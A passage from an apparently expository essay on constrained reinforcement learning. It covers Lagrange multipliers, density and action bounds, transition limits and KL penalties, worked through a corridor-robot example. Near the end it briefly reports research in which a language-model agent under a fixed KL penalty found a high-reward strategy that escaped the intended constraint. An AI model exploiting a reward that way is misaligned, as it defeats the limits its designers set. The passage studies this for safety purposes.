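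The same steps work for any limit that is linear in the density. Each pair's reward changes by the multiplier times the coefficient of $d(s,a)$ in the limit. De Cooman and Suykens derive four modifications this way, and a fifth by adding a term to the objective:

| Type | What the designer asks for | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value constraint | The expected total of each cost $c_k$ stays within its limit | $-\sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(s,a,s')$ |
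| Visitation density bounds | The share of time in a state or state-action pair stays within a range | $+\,r_L(s,a) - r_U(s,a)$ |
| Action density bounds | The probability of an action stays between $\pi_L(a \mid s)$ and $\pi_U(a \mid s)$ | $+\,r_L(s,a) - \sum_{b} r_L(s,b)\,\pi_L(b \mid s) - r_U(s,a) + \sum_{b} r_U(s,b)\,\pi_U(b \mid s)$ |
| Transition constraint | The average cost of the next transition is at most zero for every pair the policy uses | $-\,r_C(s,a)\, c(s,a,s')$ |
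| Entropy regularisation | The policy stays close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $-\,\alpha \log \dfrac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$ |

The algorithm learns the non-negative multipliers $\lambda_k$, $r_L$, $r_U$ and $r_C$, while the designer chooses the weight $\alpha$. A value constraint needs only one multiplier for the whole task, but the other three kinds of limit can need one for every state-action pair. To impose several limits at once, the designer adds up their modifications.

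The action density row looks odd because a cap on an action's probability, $d(s,a) \le \pi_U(a \mid s)\, d(s)$, involves the densities of all the actions available in the state. Suppose the operator caps the probability of choosing the corridor at 20%. The multiplier is again 4, but the corridor now loses 4 and gains 0.8, while the long route gains 0.8. Both routes then have an adjusted value of −9.2 instead of −10. The bonuses and penalties cancel on average, so the adjusted value is the true return and the objective needs no correction.

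### Limits with slack

Suppose the operator limits falls instead of crossings, to 2 per 100 deliveries. A robot that always crosses falls only once per 100 deliveries, so the limit has slack. The objective of the value problem starts out as $-6 - 0.01\lambda + 0.02\lambda = -6 + 0.01\lambda$. Any penalty would raise it, so the best multiplier is 0 and the reward stays the same. With a limit of 2 falls per 1,000 deliveries, the objective starts out as $-6 - 0.008\lambda$ and decreases until $\lambda$ reaches 400, the threshold penalty per fall from the first section.

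This is an instance of complementary slackness, the condition that at the optimum either a limit holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. De Cooman and Suykens prove a version of it for each of the four kinds of limit. A limit that has slack at the optimum can still be useful, because it may guide the policy earlier in training. Transition constraints differ slightly because they hold trivially for a pair that the policy never uses, so the penalty on that pair can stay positive, and often must in order to keep the policy from using it.

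A limit that holds with equality doesn't always determine a unique multiplier. If the operator bans crossings altogether, any multiplier of 4 or more is optimal. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study learners in which an outer loop adjusts the reward or the constraint, for example to infer an unknown constraint from an expert's behaviour. They point out that there may be more than one best policy and more than one optimal multiplier, and that the solution may not change smoothly with the constraint. An outer loop therefore can't rely on differentiating through the solution.

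### Limits that no policy can meet

Now suppose that the long route is blocked and the robot may not wait, so every delivery has to cross. No density then satisfies $x \le 0.2$. The value problem loses the inequality $v \ge -10$, and its objective becomes $-6 - 0.8\lambda$, which falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. In training, the multiplier would rise by 0.8 per round without end, and the critic's estimates would keep falling as a result. The normalised multipliers of Roy and colleagues keep both bounded, but no algorithm can make the robot satisfy the constraint.

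Impossible limits can be hard to spot. The shares of time in all states add up to 1, so lower bounds on them must not add up to more than 1, and upper bounds must not add up to less than 1. De Cooman and Suykens note that passing this check is not sufficient, because feasibility also depends on the dynamics. For example, an operator might allow the robot at most 1% of its steps in the second corridor square and require at least 5% in the third. These limits pass the check, but no policy can satisfy both of them and the flow condition, because every crossing passes through each square once.

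Much more often, the current policy breaks a limit that other policies could meet. The actor-critic version of DualCRL evaluates one fixed policy at a time. A fixed policy has only one density, and if that density breaks the limit, the evaluation problem has no solution and its multiplier would go to infinity. But the algorithm increases the multiplier only slightly before it also updates the policy. The larger penalty discourages the policy from visiting the overused states, and the multiplier stops growing once the policy meets the limit.

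If some policy meets the limit with room to spare, the multiplier at the optimum is at most how far that policy's return falls below the constrained optimum's, divided by the policy's margin. Never crossing returns 0.8 less than the constrained optimum and has a margin of 0.2, so the multiplier is at most 4. A designer who knows only that returns lie between −10 and −6 gets a bound of 4/0.2 = 20. With a limit of 1% of trips, the same calculation gives 400, although the true multiplier is still 4.

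Saxena and Aggarwal use a margin of this kind to keep the multiplier in a fixed interval. The interval's upper end is at least $4R/((1-\gamma)\,m)$, where $R$ bounds the size of a single reward and $m$ is the margin. A cap helps keep training stable, but it has to be high enough. With a cap of 3, the robot would cross on every trip.

### Ties again, and greedy learners

The density problem gives the operator a usable answer, whereas the value problem gives only a tie at −10. The solution to the density problem is $x = 0.2$, and dividing it by the density of the depot gives a policy that crosses on 20% of trips.

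De Cooman and Suykens prove that the optimal policy is greedy with respect to the adjusted values, meaning that it uses only actions with the highest adjusted value. In their summary, they make the stronger claims that greedy policies solve the constrained problem and that policies which break a constraint can no longer be greedy. The robot is a counterexample to both claims, because at a multiplier of 4, always crossing is greedy but breaks the limit. Both claims hold when the greedy policy is unique.

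This is a problem for value-based learners such as Q-learning, which store only values and derive the policy from them. The usual rule picks one of the best actions, so the robot always crosses or never does. De Cooman and Suykens's formula divides the probability equally among tied actions, so the robot would cross on 50% of trips. They accept that value-based learning generally doesn't suit constrained problems, since the solution may have to be random, and they recommend actor-critic methods when the designer doesn't know in advance whether it must be.

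An actor can represent a 20% chance, and the entropy term in the table helps it settle on it, as the randomness bonus did for soft actor-critic in the previous section. This effect weakens as the term's weight $\alpha$ shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a reference policy that chooses both routes equally often, the best crossing probability drops from 99% to 1% as the multiplier goes from 3.95 to 4.05. De Cooman and Suykens lower $\alpha$ during training, to 0.01 in one of their test tasks and 0.001 in the other. In a task whose solution is a random policy, I expect this to make the jumping return late in training.

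In the last step, Saxena and Aggarwal's learner instead returns the policy from a randomly chosen training round, and the guarantee covers the expected violation over all this randomness. In the previous section's cycle, this rule would give one operator in five a robot that always crosses.

### Four learned parts

The linear programs assume a known $P$ and $r$. DualCRL replaces them with samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Its actor-critic version can have four learned parts, and each training step draws a batch from the buffer to update them:

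1. The critic $q(s,a)$ moves towards the reward plus the current modification plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. The actor $\pi(a \mid s)$ moves towards actions that the critic rates highly.
3. The density model $d(s)$ learns how often the policy visits each state.
4. The reward modifications rise where the policy breaks a limit and fall where there is slack.

The buffer stores the original reward, and the critic adds the modification only when it uses a sample. An old crossing therefore carries the current penalty, so the robot doesn't have to cross again to learn that the penalty has gone up.

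To check a bound on visitation density, the algorithm needs the density model's estimate of $d$, which it compares with the bound. For a value constraint or a transition constraint, it can average costs over the batch instead.

The modifications must not become negative. In small problems, the algorithm stores them in a table and sets any negative entry to zero. With a neural network, De Cooman and Suykens suggest the softplus output function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive. A limit with slack should have a modification of exactly zero, which a softplus network can approach but not reach.

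The parts depend on one another, so their relative speeds matter. De Cooman and Suykens advise updating the density model faster than the actor, since otherwise it describes an outdated policy. These are the settings for their smaller task, a grid with a cliff, which they found by trial:

| Part | Learning rate | Updated every |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.02 | step |
| Density model | 0.004 | step |
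| Actor | 0.004 | 2 steps |
| Reward modifications | 0.01 | 10 steps |

If the modifications to the reward are learned too slowly, the policy breaks its limits for much of training, like the robot in the previous section that crossed 49 times in a row.

If the multipliers learn too fast, the penalty changes before the critic has caught up. Suppose the step size is 1, the multiplier is 3.3 and the critic correctly values the corridor at −9.3. The robot crosses and the multiplier rises to 4.1, so the robot should now stop crossing. But if the critic moves only halfway to its new target after each delivery, the robot crosses again while the estimate drops to −9.7, and once more while it drops to −10.3. By then the multiplier is 5.7, and it takes nine deliveries by the long route to bring it back below 4. De Cooman and Suykens warn that such overshooting can destabilise learning in a large task.

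The buffer also adds a delay. The derivations assume samples from the current policy, but a buffer also contains samples from earlier ones. In the grid task, it holds 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps. If the multiplier is updated using the average cost in such a buffer, it can keep rising after the robot has stopped crossing.

Fan and colleagues avoid a separately learned multiplier. At each update they compute a coefficient from $g_r$ and $g_c$, the gradients of the return and the cost with respect to the policy's parameters:

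$$\lambda = \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2} + \eta\,\frac{J_c(\pi) - \epsilon}{\lVert g_c \rVert}$$

and then move the parameters along $g_r - \lambda g_c$, which is the gradient for the reward $r - \lambda c$. If the robot's only parameter is $x$, then $g_r = 4$ and $g_c = 1$, so the coefficient is $4 + \eta(x - 0.2)$ and the update is $-\eta(x - 0.2)$. The crossing rate goes straight to 20%, with no search for the multiplier and no cycle. The coefficient can also turn negative, which a Lagrange multiplier cannot. The convergence proof assumes exact gradients, whereas a learner has only noisy estimates of both.

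### Continuous spaces and nonlinear limits

De Cooman and Suykens prove their results only for finite sets of states and actions. They also assume that every state has some chance of being the starting state, or that the learner explores enough to reach them all. They need this second assumption because the formula $\pi(a \mid s) = d(s,a)/d(s)$ is undefined where $d(s) = 0$. If the robot always starts at the depot and never enters the corridor, its density doesn't determine what it would do there.

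The theorems describe the exact solutions of the optimisation problems, which an algorithm that trains neural networks on samples may not find. One of the two test tasks, a simulated pendulum, shows that the method can work with continuous states and actions, but not that it does so in general. De Cooman and Suykens leave three things to future work: larger tasks, the effect of the learning rates, and the errors from replacing exact functions with trained models.

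Parts of the theory extend to continuous spaces. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues work with compact sets of states and actions, which can be continuous, and state that there is still no duality gap. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) also uses visitation densities on compact sets and notes that the achievable densities form a convex set. In practice, the harder problem is estimating the density, which *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes as the main bottleneck in continuous spaces.

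*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) allows any differentiable objective and any differentiable convex limits, rather than only those linear in the density. The reward for a state-action pair is then the derivative of the objective with respect to that pair's density, taken at the current policy. A limit $g(d) \le 0$ with multiplier $\lambda$ changes the reward by $-\lambda\,\partial g/\partial d(s,a)$. For a linear limit, this is the fixed penalty in the table, but for a nonlinear one it varies with the policy.

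A curved limit can remove the tie. The operator's limit $x \le 0.2$ allows the same policies as $x^2 \le 0.04$. With the squared version, the weighted objective is $4x - 10 - \lambda(x^2 - 0.04)$, and at the best multiplier, 10, it has a single maximum at $x = 0.2$. The penalty per crossing is now $20x$, which is above 4 when the robot crosses too often and below 4 when it crosses too rarely, so a policy that changes in small steps settles at $x = 0.2$. However, the learner needs an up-to-date estimate of $x$ to set the penalty.

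Q-learning would still fail here, because for any fixed penalty it picks one route or the other. More generally, Milosevic and Scherf point out that Q-learning doesn't work on nonlinear problems without changes, since the equation it solves no longer describes the optimal policy. They argue that methods such as PPO do carry over, because these use only a local approximation. Their demonstration used only a 5 × 5 grid, where a mixture of two policies had to stay close to a given policy while the two differed as much as possible from each other. A method designed for the geometry of the density space came close to the best solution. They too leave the extension to continuous spaces open.

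## Limits on how often states are visited

The operator's 20% limit concerns one event, entering the corridor. Other limits apply to many places at once. The owner of a fleet of electric vans may want no charging station to be overcrowded, and a farmer wants every part of a field to get the right dose of pesticide. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write such requirements as bounds on the visitation density, with a lower and an upper limit for each state:

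$$\rho_{\min}(s) \le \rho^\pi(s) \le \rho_{\max}(s) \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \rho^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

Their $\rho$ is the density from the earlier sections without the factor $1-\gamma$, so it is a discounted count of visits rather than a share of time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the counts of all states add up to 100, so an upper bound of 1 limits a state to 1% of the discounted time.

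### One multiplier per state

As the previous section derived, an upper bound turns into a penalty $\sigma_+(s)$ on its state and a lower bound into a bonus $\sigma_-(s)$. Qin and colleagues start with all of these at zero and repeat four steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward $r + \sigma_- - \sigma_+$ with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
2. Run the new policy for $N$ episodes.
3. Estimate the density. Each visit to a state at step $t$ adds $\gamma^t/N$ to that state's count.
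4. Update the penalties and bonuses with a step size $\eta_\sigma$:

$$\sigma_+ \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \sigma_+ + \eta_\sigma(\rho^\pi - \rho_{\max})\big), \qquad \sigma_- \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \sigma_- + \eta_\sigma(\rho_{\min} - \rho^\pi)\big)$$

The loop ends when the policy meets every bound and each remaining penalty or bonus belongs to a bound that holds with equality.

Suppose the operator caps each of the five squares inside the corridor at 0.2 visits per delivery. A robot that always crosses visits each square once, so each of the five penalties rises by $0.8\,\eta_\sigma$ per round. The total penalty for a crossing then rises by $4\eta_\sigma$ per round, five times as fast as with a single limit on the entrance, although both versions allow the same policies. A step size that works for one limit can therefore overshoot when many states along a route have their own limits.

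In a continuous state space, a policy almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the method cannot rely on counting visits. It uses kernel density estimation instead, which spreads the weight of each visit over a small neighbourhood. The method stores the penalties and bonuses at a sample of points and interpolates between them.

Qin and colleagues prove that the penalties end up close to optimal even if step 1 finds only a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes that the objective is strongly curved as a function of the density. Expected return is linear in the density, so the plain problem doesn't satisfy this assumption. Qin and colleagues suggest adding a curved term to the objective. Without this term, the corridor robot would still switch between always crossing and never crossing.

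### Density bounds compared with value constraints

Qin and colleagues argue that limits on the density are more general than value constraints. The expected total of a cost is a weighted sum of densities, so a value constraint $\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,c(s) \le \epsilon$ is already a limit on the density. Expressing density limits as value constraints is harder. A designer can limit visits to one state with a cost that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, but limiting visits to every state this way would require as many cost functions and value functions as there are states, or infinitely many in a continuous space.

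I think this argument is right that bounds on states are more convenient, but the two kinds of limit differ less in what they can express than it implies. A value constraint limits a sum, which separate bounds on states cannot always reproduce. If the building had two wet corridors and the operator allowed 20% of trips through them in total, the robot could split those trips between the corridors in any way, and no pair of separate caps would allow exactly the same policies. Conversely, with finitely many states and one indicator cost for each, the ordinary multiplier method has the same penalties and updates as the loop above. The practical advantage of bounds on states is that one batch of episodes gives all the counts at once, whereas a method such as CPO would need a value function for every cost.

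The paper's test on a simulated Mars rover fits this reading. The rover had to limit its time in a single dangerous area, which one cost function can express. The density method did no better than Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), a multiplier method for value constraints. Both met the limit and used similar amounts of energy.

The penalties and bonuses need a good update rule once there are many of them, as another test shows. Delivery vans had to reach a shipping centre by a short route while visiting every service point with at least a minimum frequency. Qin and colleagues compared their update rule with a random search that drew sets of multipliers, trained a policy for each and drew the next sets near the best ones. With 100 service points and a minimum density of 0.1, their method took 3.5 seconds and the search took 162. With a minimum of 0.5, their method took 154 seconds,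 and the search found no acceptable policy within its 600-second limit.

### Charging stations and spraying drones

Qin and colleagues' largest example simulates electric vehicles in Manhattan, on a road network with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. A vehicle starts at a random intersection and chooses a direction at each one. At a station, it also chooses how long to charge. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and a penalty proportional to the distance it drives. Qin and colleagues limited the density of low-energy states, so that vehicles would keep some charge, and capped the density of vehicles at each station. The two limits conflict because longer charging keeps the battery full but also makes the stations more crowded.

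They compared their method with CPO, PCPO and RCPO, after converting the density thresholds into limits on cost. On average over ten trials, all four methods kept enough energy in reserve, but only the density method kept the busiest stations within their caps. It also earned the highest reward. How strongly this result counts against value constraints depends on how the thresholds were converted. For example, a single cost summed over all stations would let one busy station exceed its cap as long as others were quiet.

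The caps also limit total use rather than crowding at any one moment. The simulation added up 2,000 single-vehicle episodes as if they were 2,000 vehicles. Discounting aside, ten vehicles that charge one after another add as much to a station's density as ten that arrive together, so a station can stay within its cap and still have a queue.

The drone in the spraying task releases a constant amount of pesticide per step, so the dose on a patch of ground depends on how long the drone spends above it. In the main test, three of the field's five regions needed a dose between 1 and 2 and the other two needed none. The density method treated the largest share of the field correctly and needed the fewest steps to reach the far corner. In two other layouts, RCPO controlled the dose about as well but took longer to get there. The reward function itself rewarded the drone for bringing the ground below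 it into the required range, which may have helped RCPO control the dose.

A third task was to make an electric motor follow a changing target speed without spending too much time at high temperatures. The density method reduced power when the motor got hot, even while the target speed stayed high. RCPO only stopped increasing the power, so the motor stayed hot for longer than the limit allowed.

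Like other multiplier methods, the density method does not guarantee that its limits are met during training, and Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early iterations.

### Steering a pendulum to one side

De Cooman and Suykens tested density bounds on a simulated pendulum that must swing up and balance upright. The controller chooses a torque, and the reward penalises distance from the upright position and, less heavily, speed and torque. Without further limits, the pendulum may swing up on either side. To discourage swing-ups on the right, they placed a small upper bound on the density of every state in the upper right quadrant. They also added a value constraint on the squared angular velocity and an entropy term to encourage exploration.

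The algorithm estimated the density from the last 5,000 visited states with a Gaussian kernel. After 50,000 training steps, ten independently trained policies were each run for four episodes, and the pendulum's time in each state was plotted. The pendulum swung up on the left and avoided the highest speeds. It used the lower right quadrant only to gain momentum and the upper right mainly to steady itself near the top. The evidence is a comparison of density plots, with no numerical measure of how closely the policies kept to the bound.

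Some other visits to the upper right quadrant remained because episodes start at random positions, some of them inside the quadrant, and no policy can prevent this. By the flow condition, the density of a state is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability of starting there. If a quarter of episodes started in the quadrant and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the pendulum would spend at least 0.25% of its discounted time there even if it always left after one step, so no policy could meet a limit below that.

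### Limits on several measurements together

A designer may also care about the overall pattern of visits rather than any particular state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) have the agent record several measurements at each step, such as whether it hit a rock and which square it visited. The expected discounted totals of these measurements must lie in a convex set chosen by the designer, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Value constraints and density bounds are special cases. A limit on the distance between the visitation density and a uniform distribution is a new kind of constraint, because it depends on all the states jointly.

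The APPROPO algorithm trains a policy on a weighted sum of the measurements, estimates the resulting totals, and then changes the weights to penalise totals outside the allowed set. After many rounds, it returns a mixture of the policies it has found, and the agent draws one at random for each episode. If the set is reachable, the mixture's distance from it after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from errors due to imperfect training and measurement.

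Miryoosefi and colleagues tested such limits on a small grid with rocks, where 5% of actions were replaced by random ones. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the return at least −0.17. In a second version, the visitation density also had to stay within a distance of 0.12 from the uniform distribution over the upper right half of the grid. Over 25 runs, both versions met the safety limit and earned about as much as RCPO after a similar number of steps, around 8,000. The second version also spread its visits more evenly, a constraint that RCPO cannot impose.

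Such mixtures are impractical for neural networks. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* instead gives a guarantee for the final policy. Its method maximises the entropy of the visitation density, so that the agent explores widely, and subtracts a squared penalty when the density violates a convex constraint. In a grid world, 97% of the policies saved late in training were within 0.1 of the limit, compared with 65% for a multiplier method. The proof covers only finite spaces, and its bound on the number of episodes grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

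A squared penalty with a fixed weight leaves a small violation. If the operator penalises a crossing rate $x$ above 20% by $\beta(x-0.2)^2$, the best rate is $0.2 + 2/\beta$. This is 30% for $\beta = 20$ and 21% for $\beta = 200$, so the designer has to increase the weight to bring the rate closer to the limit.

Neither density bounds nor convex sets can express every useful rule. Suppose that if the robot takes the corridor on more than 10% of trips, it must visit a drying station on at least half of all trips. This rule allows a policy that takes the corridor on 10% of trips and never visits the station. It also allows one that always takes the corridor and visits the station on half of its trips. An even mixture of the two takes the corridor on 55% of trips and visits the station on 25%, which breaks the rule, so the allowed set is not convex. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources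 Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that density-constrained learning does not natively support if-then rules. To use it as a baseline, the paper imposes either the negated condition or the conclusion as a separate bound, and each is stricter than the original rule.

### Estimating a density from samples

All these methods depend on an estimate of the density, which gets worse quickly as the number of state variables grows. The pendulum has two, its angle and its speed. Dividing each into ten ranges makes 100 cells, so 5,000 samples give an average of 50 per cell. The motor task has six variables, so the same division makes a million cells, and 5,000 samples leave at least 99.5% of them empty. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the density of the temperature alone. This works whenever the designer knows which variables matter, but in that case a few indicator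 costs on temperature ranges could have much the same effect.

A bound on how often a state is visited has no clear meaning for a robot that sees through a camera, because the robot hardly ever receives the same image twice. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), which trains agents to spread their visits widely, notes that a uniform target over such observations can be difficult to estimate and that no policy may be able to reach it. Its method compares states through a learned representation, so the result, according to the paper, is uniformity over representations rather than raw observations. A density bound on a learned representation would have the same problem, because an inspector could not tell directly which real situations it limits.

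*Geometric Time Score Estimators* (Venugopal, Liu et al., 2026) measures how well current methods estimate the density of future states from a given state and action. It compares the estimates with the true densities by rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts all cases in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. On a five-step problem with two-dimensional states, the best of seven existing methods reached 0.78. In a larger two-dimensional maze, the best reached 0.56 for nearby goals and 0.30 for distant ones. The paper's own estimator, which builds up the density through a series of intermediate distributions, reached 0.63 for nearby goals and 0.55 for distant ones.

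This task is harder than estimating one overall density, so the results don't carry over directly to the pendulum. But the test is more lenient than a density bound, because it checks only whether the densities are in the right order. An estimator that reported every density at half its true value would get the maximum score of 1, and a policy trained with it could visit each capped state twice as often as allowed.

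De Cooman and Suykens use the ratio between the bound and the estimated density, so a small absolute error in a rarely visited state can change the update a lot. They also update the reward only from sampled states, so the bonus for a neglected state grows only if that state appears in a batch or the network generalises from similar ones. When it uses a table of counts, the loop by Qin and colleagues raises the bonus even for a state the agent has never visited.

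### Late visits

Even an exact density can obscure violations late in an episode, because discounting gives later visits less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step 300 has a weight of $0.99^{300}$, about 5% of the weight of a visit at step 0, and all the steps from 300 onwards together make up only 4.9% of the total weight. A patrol robot that stays out of the corridor for 300 steps and then parks in it for good therefore has a discounted share of 4.9% there, which meets a cap of 5%. Over a shift of 1,000 steps, however, the robot spends 70% of its time in the corridor.

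Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 gives the late steps 74% of the weight, but the learner then needs much longer episodes to estimate the density. A designer can also drop discounting and set separate limits for each time step. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) writes the bounds by Qin and colleagues in this form for episodes of fixed length, with squared penalties for violations. Under such limits, the patrol robot would break its limit at step 300 and every later step. The learner must then estimate the density of every state at every step.

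### One run and many runs

A density is an average over all the runs a policy could produce. Suppose a spraying drone should treat a patch once per flight. It could treat the patch twice on half its flights and skip it on the rest, and the average dose would be right even though the dose was wrong on every flight.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies when this difference changes which policy is best. It doesn't for linear objectives and linear constraints, because the expected total over a few runs equals the total computed from the density. This covers value constraints and density bounds, but only in expectation. For curved objectives, such as entropy or the distance to an expert's density, the policy that is best on average over infinitely many runs can be a poor choice for one run. The paper's bound on the loss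 shrinks with the square root of the number of runs and grows with episode length, so it is weakest for a long task that the agent performs once.

In one of their examples, an agent has six steps to spread its visits evenly over three states. The policy with the best density picks actions at random, so some of its runs are uneven. A policy with a memory of its past states makes no random choices and visits the states equally often in every run. The same happened when the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The tally that let the corridor robot cross on every fifth delivery works the same way.

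Memory makes the learning problem larger, though. Mutti and colleagues turn the single-run problem into an ordinary one by treating the whole history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 1,024 states, the number of intersections in the Manhattan example, there are about $10^{30}$ sequences of ten states. A tally of visits is much smaller, but it works only if the designer knows in advance which visits to count.

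## Limits on action probabilities, on transitions and on distance from a reference policy

A bound on visits limits how often a policy reaches a state, but a designer may also want to limit what the policy does there. The action density bounds of De Cooman and Suykens do this by keeping each action's probability within a set range.

For the corridor robot, capping the probability of choosing the corridor at 20% is the same as capping crossings at 20% of deliveries, because the robot makes that choice once per delivery. The two caps differ if the robot can repeat the choice. Suppose the cap is 50% and the robot may also wait at the depot for a step, at the usual reward of −1. The best policy then enters the corridor with probability 50% and otherwise waits and tries again. It waits one step on average, for an average return of −7, compared with −8 for taking the long route half the time. The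 robot stays within the cap at every step but crosses the corridor on every delivery. A cap of 0.5 corridor entries per delivery would rule this out.

Bounds on visits have the opposite weakness, because they may not restrict behaviour in situations the robot rarely encounters. If the robot reaches a loading ramp on 1% of deliveries, a limit of 0.02 full-speed ramp descents per delivery lets it descend at full speed every time. An action bound applies on the ramp no matter how rarely the robot gets there.

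Action bounds are also easier to check, since the policy's own output gives the probabilities. De Cooman and Suykens's update rule contains the estimated density of the state, but if the state-action density is computed as $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the estimate cancels. Feasibility is simpler too. In each state the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, and no lower bound may exceed its upper bound. Some policy then meets them all, whatever the dynamics. (An upper bound of 0 has the same effect as masking the action.)

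### Deploying the likeliest action

Engineers often sample a policy's actions at random during training, then have the deployed policy always take its most likely action. With the 20% cap, that action is the long route, so the deployed robot never crosses. It stays within the limit, but its return falls from −9.2 to −10. With a 60% cap, the trained policy has a return of −7.6 and its most likely action is the corridor, so the deployed robot crosses on every delivery and breaks the limit.

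Lower bounds can fail in the same way. A robot that must inspect the floor on at least 30% of deliveries, and inspects it on exactly 30%, never inspects it after the switch. In the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent chooses at random between two regions, and a fixed choice would leave one of them unvisited. A designer who wants a robot without random choices therefore has to train and test it that way, or give it a memory such as the tally of past crossings.

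### Limits on transitions

In control engineering, people often want to avoid abrupt changes of state or control, for example so that a vehicle rides comfortably. De Cooman and Suykens attach a cost $c(s,a,s')$ to each transition and offer two versions of the limit:

$$d(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[c(s,a,s')\big] \le 0 \quad \text{(average)}, \qquad d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,c(s,a,s') \le 0 \quad \text{(immediate)}$$

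To allow speed to change by up to 0.5 m/s per step, the designer sets the cost to the change in speed minus 0.5. The limit applies to each state-action pair separately, so one jerky step violates it even if the rest of the drive is smooth. Under a value constraint, smooth driving elsewhere could make up for that step.

The average version in effect bans every pair whose expected cost is positive. A pair's expected cost depends on the environment, not the policy, so the policy can satisfy the limit for such a pair only by never using it. The limit has no effect on pairs whose expected cost is zero or negative. The designer doesn't have to list the banned pairs, because the learner finds them from sampled costs.

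The immediate version requires every possible transition to have a cost of zero or less. Suppose one corridor square is slippery, and the step across it ends in a fall 1% of the time. A fall costs 0.98 and a safe step costs −0.02. The expected cost is −0.01, so the average version permits the step, but the immediate version forbids it, and therefore every crossing, because a fall has a cost above zero.

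Limiting changes of control requires a cost that also depends on the next action $a'$. De Cooman and Suykens derive this version for actor-critic learning, with one multiplier for each combination of two consecutive state-action pairs. With 100 states and 5 actions, there can be 250,000 multipliers. A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, as most neural-network policies do, can make forbidden changes rare but cannot exclude them. The policy also needs its previous action as an input, because whether the next action is abrupt depends on the previous one.

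### Two experiments beside a cliff

De Cooman and Suykens tested these limits on a standard grid in which the agent walks from the lower left corner to the lower right. The squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping onto the cliff gives −100.

In the first experiment, two squares near the edge were unstable, so each had a very small upper bound on its visitation density. Two ridges made sideways movement difficult, so horizontal moves on them had a positive transition cost. After 20,000 steps, a value-based learner had found a path around both. The density bounds also lowered the value of moves from neighbouring squares towards the unstable ones. The transition costs lowered the value of horizontal moves on the ridges but not vertical ones. De Cooman and Suykens note that bounds on state-action densities could have achieved much the same. A value-based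 learner can cope with this task because both limits are bans or nearly so, which a deterministic policy can satisfy.

In the second experiment, an entropy term with weight $\alpha$ kept the policy close to a cautious teacher that moved as far from the cliff as possible. Action bounds pushed the other way by requiring a probability above 50% of moving down from nearly every square in the top row. Early in training, the agent copied the teacher. As $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.01 and the learned bonuses for moving down grew, it left the top row, and by 50,000 steps it had found a shorter path closer to the cliff. The reward also favours that path, so the final result doesn't show how much the bounds contributed. They probably mattered more in the middle of training, when they made the agent explore below the top row. An action with a probability above 50% is always the most likely one, so an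 agent that satisfies such a bound would still choose that action if it switched to always taking its most likely action.

### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The teacher in the second experiment is a reference policy. Staying close to one is attractive when a designer trusts some existing behaviour but can't list everything that makes it acceptable. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

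$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference robot crosses on 1% of deliveries, a policy that crosses on 20% is 0.43 nats away and one that always crosses is 4.6 nats away. If the reference never crosses, any nonzero probability of crossing makes the divergence infinite.

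Most methods, including those used by developers of language models, reduce the reward by $\alpha$ times the divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy is then the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. For the robot, the odds of crossing are the reference odds times $e^{4/\alpha}$, where 4 is the advantage of the short cut. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot crosses on 36% of deliveries, and its policy is about 1 nat from the reference. If the long route grows by 4 steps, the robot crosses on 97% of deliveries under the same penalty, and its policy is 4.3 nats from the reference. A limit of 1 nat would hold the rate at about 36% in both cases.

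In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a language model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. They instead built a policy network that takes a KL budget as an input and cannot exceed it.

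### How small differences add up

The expected sum of the divergences at each step equals the divergence between whole trajectories. An average of 0.01 nats per step looks negligible, but over 500 steps it comes to 5 nats. If an event has probability $p$ under the reference policy, a budget of $B$ nats allows any probability $q$ with

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le B$$

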